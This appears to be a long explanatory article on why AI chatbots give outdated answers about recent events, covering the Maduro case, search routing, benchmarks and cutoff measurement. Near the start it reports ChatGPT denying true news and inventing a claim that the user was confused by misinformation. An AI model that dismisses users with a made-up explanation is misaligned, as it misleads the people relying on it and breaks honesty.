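On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the reply, which attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, also rejected the premise and wrote that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

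Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, according to Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. No training text can cover an event a few hours old, so their correct answers must have come from a search or some other live source. ChatGPT's denial was outdated, since all of it had been true the day before, but its explanation of why the user was confused was invented.

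*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a reported cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disputes this in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). When its researchers put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the system had searched the web for them but not for *Wired*. They argue that it is a product defect when a company advertises live search but its product doesn't use it to answer a plain question about the news.

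Marcus attributes the failure to a limit of the technology. He argues that language models are tied to the time of their training and have no stable picture of the world that they can revise, and that developers add everything else on top. When he tried the question a couple of hours after the failure, ChatGPT no longer made the error. He took this to mean that OpenAI had patched that one case, and he expects the same kind of error to keep coming back.

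The Tow Center's retest is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 5 January there was far more coverage to find and, if Marcus is right about the patch, OpenAI had also changed the system. The chatbots that answered correctly on the first day are better evidence that the failure lies in not looking things up, because their models had cutoffs too. A cutoff explains why a model without search gets such a question wrong, but ChatGPT had search. Marcus's reading is compatible with this, since a model that cannot update itself depends on a search every time. He and the Tow Center differ mainly on whether developers can make that search reliable.

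### How an assistant decides whether to search

Before the user types anything, the system prompt usually gives the model today's date, and it may add facts newer than the training text. For example, the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and taken office. Such additions cover only the changes someone thought to include, and they also go out of date.

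A system prompt can also tell the model when to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reprints instructions that require a search whenever a query could benefit from up-to-date information or the model is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current. The instructions also cover requests that depend indirectly on a current fact. For example, if a user wants a picture of the current president, the model must first check who that is.

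A system with a search tool may not use it. OpenAI says on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that search is enabled by default for all its models. But as CJR points out, live search takes computing resources and slows the reply, so platforms use automated routing to decide which queries get it. The routing relies on signals in the prompt and its context, and the companies do not disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud". The system therefore devoted less computation to it, which could have led to an answer from old data.

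If the query reaches a model with a search tool, the model decides whether to search by predicting text. To search, it writes a short request in a fixed format, which the software recognises and carries out. If it starts writing an answer instead, no search takes place. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, suggests that this choice probably depends on how uncertain the model is about its answer and whether the question seems to concern events after its training.

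After a search, the model has to read the results. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes this as a loop. The model writes a query, receives documents and repeats this until it judges the evidence sufficient or uses up its budget. It then has to choose evidence that is relevant, reliable and from the right time.

A model that treats an old fact as certain can fail to start this process at all. Take again the model that is 95% sure that Galtier coaches PSG, and suppose it searches only when its confidence is below 90%. If it is asked in 2026 who coaches PSG, it will not search, although it would if it allowed for the chance that he had since left. An instruction to search when "remotely uncertain" likewise has no effect on a model that isn't uncertain.

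The model then can't discover its mistake, because it skips the search that would correct the old fact. Both chatbots treated the news in the Maduro question as the user's error. An old fact can also make a model stop searching too soon. If the first page it finds is from 2025 and matches what it learned, the evidence may look sufficient.

### Searches that never happen

In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro with search enabled for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. The model recommended an afternoon at the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027, without checking whether it was open. When they asked whether the museum would be open, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

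They built a benchmark from such pairs, using people who had died or left office after each model's reported cutoff. A direct question asks, for example, whether Anne Hidalgo is still mayor of Paris, a post she left in March 2026. The indirect request doesn't mention her, but asks which leaders of major European capitals could sign a pledge for their cities supporting an urban planning idea closely associated with her. The answer counts as wrong if it includes her.

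To ensure that a correct answer required a search, Phukan and colleagues gave each request to the model several times with search switched off. They kept a request only if the model recommended the person every time. They then tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

At high effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly all configurations. Accuracy was lower on the indirect requests, as the table shows for each model using its built-in search.

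| Change | Median drop, low effort | Median drop, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| The person has died | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| The person has left office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

The smaller drop for offices probably reflects how routinely officeholders change, which makes models more inclined to check.

Phukan and colleagues also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 configurations, the model never searched to check whether the person was alive in more than 75% of the failures on deaths. For offices, the median share was 50%. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest accuracy on requests about deaths and made no search for 23% of them, compared with less than 8% for every other model. At low effort, GPT-5.4 made no search for 58.5% of these requests and trailed the open models by 34 to 52.5 points. At high effort, it searched on 97.5%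 of them and did better than every other model.

This is good evidence that the information was available and that many errors came from not looking for it. High effort may help in other ways too, so the improvement in GPT-5.4 may not be due to searching alone. The percentages also describe deliberately difficult cases, in which the model was certain to give the outdated recommendation unless something corrected it, so they don't show how often ordinary travel plans or guest lists contain an outdated fact.

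Skipping a search is often the right decision. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compares a version of GPT that searches for almost every query with one that can skip searching. On simple questions about fixed facts, the second version never searched, and both answered everything correctly. On trending topics, the second version covered 51% of the subject on average, compared with 72% for the first. It also reported that the British boxer Ricky Hatton, who died in September 2025, was alive, although, as with Maduro, the query itself ("ricky hatton cause of death") contained the news.

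Models search much more often when a question explicitly asks about the present. Kale rewrote questions such as who ran a certain company in 2021 to ask who runs it now. He kept 288 whose answers had changed after the latest of the cutoffs for four OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of these questions without being told to. A word like "current" seems enough to prompt a search most of the time, but a request for an itinerary contains no such word.

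### Error rates with and without search

The clearest way to see the value of search is to ask the same questions without it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a test that did this with questions about US and Canadian news over 14 days. The chatbots got 3% to 11% of the questions wrong with search and 39% to 49% wrong without it. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 a day to 12.2, so its strong results depended almost entirely on search.

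The models answered more than half of the questions correctly without search, although the questions came from current news. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, and others may have been about things that had not changed.

Kale's tests allow a similar comparison for facts that don't change. He used 783 questions that included a date, all about periods before the models' cutoffs, and allowed up to two searches. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the current version of his paper, which reports tests from August 2026. The last column gives the results for questions about the 288 changed facts, which a model could not answer from its training text.

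| Model | Fixed facts, no search | Fixed facts, search available | Changed facts, search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.5% | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.9% | 13.2% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.7% | 15.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.6% | 25.3% | 39.2% |

For fixed facts, access to search removed between half and two thirds of the errors. For changed facts, even the best model got about three answers in ten wrong. Kale did not design the two sets of questions to be directly comparable, and he marked answers by exact matching against a list of accepted wordings, which may have rejected a few correct ones. None of the four models is its developer's newest.

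The models searched on at least 87.5% of the changed facts, so missed searches can account for at most 12.5 percentage points of the errors in the last column. This means more than half of each model's errors came after a search. Phukan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for deaths because their requests give no hint that anything might have changed.

Search also made the models overconfident when Kale asked for a confidence score with each answer. A user who sees that a chatbot can browse may also trust its answers too much.

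Developers' own publications are less useful here. OpenAI's help page recommends search for more recent information but gives no error rates. Google's factual accuracy benchmark includes web search, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help. Google's own model ranks first, as the article points out, but outside data sources and a private set of test questions offer some protection against bias.

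### Tests by fact-checkers and broadcasters

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published the first report of a longer project in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers by hand. They used five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
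- Transparency: whether the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

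Full Fact's study began in mid-July and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. But Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. The Turkish news channel TRT Haber describes several cases. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken office in July. Several chatbots gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025, and in some answers Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as current.

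Models also answered some questions inconsistently. Asked when England last won a major football tournament, various models said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship; 2022 is outdated, the year of the same team's previous win. The answers could have varied because the models searched on some days and not on others, but random token sampling could also produce this variation in a model that has learned both dates.

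The interpretation of these errors depends heavily on whether search was switched on, and some of the answers help show whether it was. When asked how many migrants had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, most of the models gave correct figures. Their training text could hardly have contained those figures so soon after the period ended, so these models must have had access to live information for that question.

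Gemini also got the question wrong on 4 August. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini found figures only a few days old but used them incorrectly, so this error came after a successful lookup. The cause of DeepSeek's answer about Starmer is less clear, because the answer would look the same whether search was unavailable, the model skipped it or it relied on an old page.

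Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* describes an informal test with the same ambiguity. With search enabled, Claude named the iPhone 17 series as the newest, although Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Yet it correctly described a new feature of the iPhone's latest software and identified the winner of the 2026 World Cup. The test had too few questions to show how common such errors are, but it shows that one assistant can give both current and outdated answers about the same subject.

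Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the answers came in the same confident tone whether or not they were current. He called on the companies to have their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

The study with the widest reach is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries put a set of 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025), the assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time.

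The 45% figure, often quoted as an error rate, reflects much more than whether facts were right or current. The journalists also assessed sourcing, the accuracy of quotations, missing context and whether the assistant passed off opinion as fact. An answer with a correct, current fact could therefore count against an assistant because of a bad citation. The figure does not directly measure how often assistants fail to search.

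The BBC's earlier study contains clearer examples of outdated answers. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot described Rishi Sunak as still prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as still first minister of Scotland after both had left office. The study also found errors in answers citing a source that could have supplied the right information. Of the answers citing BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles had been altered or did not appear in the article.

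### Errors made after a search

In Kale's tests on changed facts, most failures came from badly worded queries and poor choices of source. Models less often failed to use what the pages contained. He also ran the same questions through a separate system that used Google Search, and accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points, to between 85% and 91%. That system presumably searched every time, but missed searches can account for at most 12.5 of those points. The rest must come from other differences, such as better search results.

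A second search rarely made up for a failed first one. On the fixed facts, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time after one search and 65% of the time after two. Models search again mainly when the question is hard or the first results are poor, so the drop doesn't show that the extra search did harm.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models on live questions for six days in January 2026. The best two, Doubao-Seed and GLM-4.7, averaged only 46%. The models often relied on the short extracts in search results and didn't open an authoritative page to check them. An extract can easily leave out an article's date, which is the only sign that the article is old.

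Some questions required the model to identify a person or organisation from a past event, then find out something about their situation now. After finding the event, models often kept using its date and answered the second part for the wrong time. Asked where the coach who won a certain final in 2020 works today, for instance, a model making this error would name his club in 2020. The researchers added an instruction to the system prompt to prioritise the current date over any dates in the search results. Accuracy on these questions rose, but only to 40.4%.

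A model that looks something up can still answer wrongly, because an old page can override a fact it has learned correctly, or a new page can fail to correct an outdated one. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Jian Xie and colleagues found that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned. But when given passages on both sides, the models tended to favour the side that agreed with their training. Those models are now old, but a search for a recently changed fact usually returns pages supporting both the old answer and the new one.

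Sources can also be current but unreliable. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. Citing a state outlet is not an error in itself. Forum AI also graded the answers with its own AI model, so the exact rates need independent confirmation.

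Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. In a separate trial that Full Fact (2026) described in August, several models repeated false claims both before and after the charity published articles about those claims. The trial recorded 39 major errors in five months. When a model repeated a claim that Full Fact had already checked, the right answer was online, but the model either did not search for it, did not find it or did not follow it.

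## How is a model's knowledge of recent events measured?

Developers deciding when a chatbot should search usually use the model's reported cutoff to judge how far its knowledge reaches, but a model can have more than one cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both are June 2026. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. An event in May 2025 therefore falls within the period covered by Haiku 4.5's training data but after its reliable cutoff.

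Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff month for all four of its current models. OpenAI gives cutoff dates to the day on its model pages *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| Model | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 |

According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. Without search, Fable 5.2's knowledge of the news was more than four months out of date on the day of its release.

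A reported cutoff also doesn't show how much of the training text describes the final months before that date, or whether newer text on a subject outweighs older text. Researchers estimate this by testing how well a model predicts texts from different dates, or by asking it about events whose dates are known.

### Comparing dated versions of a text

*Dated Data*, by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the text better matches what the model learned.

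Suppose two versions of an encyclopedia entry differ only in the name of a football coach. Each version has ten tokens, one of which is the name, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the nine shared tokens. If it also assigns 0.5 to the old name but only 0.05 to the new one, the old version has a perplexity of 2.0 and the new version 2.5. In a passage of 512 tokens, the same change would raise the perplexity only from 2.00 to 2.01, so the method needs many documents.

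The researchers took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. In a check on three of the models, as few as 100 articles gave consistent results.

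| Models | Wikipedia text that developers included | Month of lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | Copy from March 2020, three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | Copy from March 2023, once | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None from Wikipedia's own site; other web pages up to February 2023 | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's effective cutoff is more than three years earlier than its newest copy of Wikipedia. To find out why, the researchers searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of openly available training data for other versions of the same articles.

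They found that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web at intervals. A copy from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles from as early as 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data dated from before 2023, so old text outnumbered new text, as in the example of 90 old passages and ten new ones.

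The other cause is that developers miss some duplicates. Their software overlooks copies with small differences, such as two documents in one popular collection that differ only in spacing and line breaks. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's site, but other sites reproduce its articles. Old versions can therefore enter the training data several times, while the newest appears once.

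However, removing duplicates doesn't always make a model more current. Pythia also has a version trained on data without duplicates. Deduplication removed the deliberate repetition of the March 2020 copy, and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This suggests that a developer can make the effective cutoff later by repeating the newest version of a source, provided that the repeated text outweighs the older copies.

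The researchers also measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020, and the result was simpler. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, about when their data ended. Newspapers seldom rewrite old articles, so the training data contains few earlier versions of them.

The method requires the probability of each token, as does van Adrichem and colleagues' estimate from verb tenses, and the developers of many chatbots don't release these probabilities. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts the wording of a page, not how it answers a question. A model could predict the 2019 version of the PSG article best and still name the current coach when the prompt includes a date. The study tested older models with open training data, so the size of the gap may be different for today's chatbots.

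### Looking for a break in accuracy

Any chatbot can be tested by asking it questions about recent events. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft some 8,400 questions from news reports, then reviewed them by hand and kept those that a model was unlikely to answer correctly without reports of the event. A typical question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, because anyone could answer them in advance.

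Each model had to give a short answer or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 then scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

A model's scores should drop where its knowledge ends, but individual scores vary too much to show the date. Change-point detection divides the series of scores into parts so that the scores in each part stay close to their average. For example, a model might score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 on eight questions, ordered by date. For each possible division, the method adds up the squared differences between the scores and the average of their part, then adds a fixed penalty for each break between parts. The table shows the lowest total for each number of breaks when the penalty is 1.

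| Breaks | Sum of squared differences | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| One, after the fourth question | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Two | 1.25 | 2 | 3.25 |

One break gives the lowest total, so the method places the end of the model's knowledge after the fourth question. The result depends on the penalty. With a penalty of only 0.2, the best division would have five breaks, one at every change in the scores. Pęzik and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT, which finds the best division efficiently and doesn't require the number of breaks to be set in advance. An earlier public test, CutoffBench, uses sports results and financial data to estimate a single threshold.

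Anthropic reports a January 2025 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4. When Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, it answered April 2024. Their test showed breaks in February 2023 and December 2024.

| Date of the events | Average score, from 0 to 2 | Questions the model declined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
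| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

The second break is close to Anthropic's date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, after which Anthropic added a smaller amount of newer text. A model trained in several stages could have a break for each.

The method could also show a gradual decline as two breaks, because it fits a constant average to each part. People keep writing about an event for years, so training text collected in early 2025 probably contains less about a typical event of 2024 than about one of 2021.

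The dates of the breaks are another reason for caution. At least eleven models from nine developers have their first break in the week of 19 February 2023 or the week after. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training within the same two weeks. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that all the companies collect, would explain the coincidence better. Such a change can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 and Grok 4 have no break before late 2024.

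The first break for Claude Sonnet 4 also seems to occur because the model declined to answer more often when asked about events after February 2023. Assuming every declined question scored zero, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 points both before and after that month. The test can't show whether the model declined because it lacked the facts or because it had become more cautious about recent dates.

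Other models often keep answering after their knowledge runs out. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has a reported cutoff of July 2024, but its only break is in September 2023. It declined only 32% of the questions about later events, and its average score on all of them was 0.19, so most of its answers were wrong. The model also gave its own cutoff as September 2021, so a user who relied on that claim would underestimate how much it knows. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only about 13% of questions after its break, compared with 46% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

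Some of the points a model scores after a break come from luck or grading errors. A model that guesses which of two tennis players won a semi-final has a 50% chance of being right. Pęzik and colleagues also warn that the grader might accept "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025", although the boxer died in March of that year. Such an error would hide the outdated knowledge that the test is meant to detect. For one model they checked, 20 of the 252 answers about events after its cutoff received full marks, too few to hide the break.

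### Tests of facts that change

LLMLagBench tests models with questions about events, whose answers don't change. A model can therefore pass and still give an outdated answer when someone asks who holds an office now. Measuring how often models give outdated answers requires questions about facts that have changed and a way to keep the reference answers current.

Dhingra and colleagues published their Wikidata statements in 2021 as a test called TempLAMA. Each statement comes with a year, so the answer stays correct, but the test includes nothing after 2020. RealTime QA, which Jungo Kasai and colleagues started in 2022, took new questions every week from the quizzes on news websites. On this test, GPT-3 tended to return outdated answers when the documents supplied with a question didn't contain the current answer. In 2023 Tu Vu and colleagues released FreshQA, a set of 600 questions sorted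 by whether their answers never change, change slowly or change fast, with a separate group for questions that contain a false premise. The questions stay largely the same, and the team updates the answers.

Updating answers by hand takes continual work, so newer tests automate it. The six-day test of live questions in January 2026 used programs to fetch the correct answers from the web, and the 14-day test of commercial chatbots drew its questions from the news during that period. Their results aren't comparable because the questions and models differ. Scores from live tests are generally hard to compare, because if the questions change every week, a newer model may score higher in June than an older one did in January only because June's questions were easier. Testing the older model on June's questions too would allow a fair comparison.

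Phukan and colleagues kept their test current by using deaths and departures from office that happened after each model's reported cutoff. They also ran a check with search switched off, which confirmed that the model still relied on the old fact.

### When the answer key goes out of date

Many researchers still use fixed answer keys. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual accuracy. One of them, SelfAware, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, although the correct answer is now India.

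The researchers used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change. They then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the old answer keys and the responses of eight models. The table shows how often the old key differed from the answer they found, and how often GPT-4o-mini gave the newer answer but was marked wrong under the old key. Both figures are shares of the time-sensitive questions only.

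| Test and year of release | Key out of date | Current answer from GPT-4o-mini marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware, 2023 | 28% | 22% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so 64% would mean that nearly two thirds of the time-sensitive answers had reversed in six years. Errors in finding or matching answers probably explain part of this. When annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about 10% did not accurately reflect the evidence the search had found.

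A key can mark a current answer wrong only if the key is outdated, so the third column can't exceed the second. For Natural Questions, the two are almost equal, which would mean that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated key, even though its reported cutoff of October 2023 was almost two years before the search. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the web pages, so the answers may have matched partly because the same model produced both. Qwen2.5-14B, which decided when more searching was needed, also had fairly high rates. For the six models that didn't help prepare the answers, the share of current answers marked wrong was between about 8% and 20%, depending on the test. These figures are more reliable, though errors in the retrieved answers affect them too.

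Outdated text in the prompt can pull a model's answers toward old information. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage. When Jiang and colleagues left the passage out, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the newer answers 2.7 percentage points more often than with the old answer key. When they included it, the model agreed with the old key 12.2 points more often than with the newer answers. A model that answers from an old passage is doing the task as intended, so this shift doesn't show that it lacks newer knowledge.

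### Hidden knowledge and leaks

A test can also underestimate a model's knowledge. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose cutoff OpenAI reports as October 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt stating that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco.

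The researchers note that this may not be hidden knowledge. News reports had already discussed a possible visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date. But the example matters for tests that look for a break in accuracy, such as LLMLagBench, which found one in the same version of GPT-4o at the end of October 2023. The model declined 99% of questions about events after that. If OpenAI trained it to decline such questions, the break may reflect that training, and some of the model's knowledge may be more recent. Many of the questions contain the date of the event, so the model could decline them based on the date alone.

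Facts from after the cutoff can also enter a model after pretraining. Some developers' cutoffs refer only to the pretraining data, and the user preferences they collect afterwards can contain newer information. Paleka and colleagues expect the amount of newer information to be small. A few such facts would be hard to detect by asking the model questions, since lucky guesses and grading errors also cause some answers about events after the cutoff to be marked correct.

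The software around the model is a larger source of leaks. A system prompt may mention recent events, as Anthropic's did with the 2024 US election, and a search tool can supply almost anything. Testers who want to measure what the model itself learned therefore have to control both, which is easier through a company's programming interface (API). OpenAI lists web search as an optional tool for GPT-6 Astra in its API, whereas the ChatGPT app has search enabled by default.

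Some researchers leave search on but restrict it to pages from before a certain date, to test how a system would have answered at that time. Search engines don't enforce such limits reliably. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and asked only for results from January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, and older articles may display newer headlines beside the text.

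Later knowledge can also affect which old pages a search returns. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page in such a list were old, the selection would still reveal something about later events.

The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. A model asked which of two players won a tennis semi-final in September 2025 can learn from the question that both reached it. Forecasting tests have a similar problem when the model can work out the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester already has the correct answer in 2025, it must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting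 dataset had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

Paleka and colleagues recommend using only events from at least a few months after the reported cutoff, in case the model has unreported knowledge of later events. The release date is a safer limit, because developers rarely change a model's parameters after releasing it, although they may still update its system prompt. As cutoffs move closer to release dates, the two rules give nearly the same result. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so a three-month margin would extend past its release on 1 September.

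## Can a model tell that its answer is doubtful or out of date?

Even if developers know a model's cutoff, the system still has to decide for each question whether to answer, abstain or search. It can decide well only if something in the model differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model would be right on 70 of 100 questions, and that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the penalty for a 75% confidence target. Answering everything scores 70 − 90 = −20 points. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always abstaining, which scores 0, while a model that can tell them apart perfectly scores 70.

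A model can use doubt to decide when to search only if it has a reliable internal signal of doubt. If models have that signal and still guess, post-training is probably the cause, and different rewards could help. If nothing inside the model distinguishes outdated answers from current ones, neither different rewards nor searches triggered by doubt will catch them, and the system needs another rule for when to search.

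### Confidence in what an answer means

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was right. The estimates distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, and larger models did better. Models also judged an answer better after seeing many of their own attempts at the same question. The researchers then trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question at all, which the models learned easily for the kinds of questions used in training.

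*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains where this confidence could come from. A model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the answer. The researchers therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

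Researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often.

Nobody trained these models to be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute their calibration to the cross-entropy loss, and their argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' reason for expecting little miscalibration after pretraining. If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

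To make this adjustment, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onward, so it must have some estimate of which answer it will give before it writes anything. The researchers tested this by training small sets of extra parameters to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models for which this was easy were also better calibrated. Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the attempts.

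The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no improvement of this kind left to make. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and have only partial proofs that it does. Many of the post-trained models they tested were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one with preference optimisation was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues had found that most of the harm to calibration occurred during fine-tuning, so it is unclear which stage matters more.

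Developers can therefore estimate how uncertain a base model is by asking it the same question several times. This helps detect invented answers that vary between attempts. But the theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. In the earlier example of 90 old passages and ten new ones, a model that matches the text assigns 90% probability to the former officeholder. If the office changed hands after the training text ended, all 50 attempts may give the old name.

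### How a familiar name can prevent "I don't know"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for what makes it decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how features influence one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

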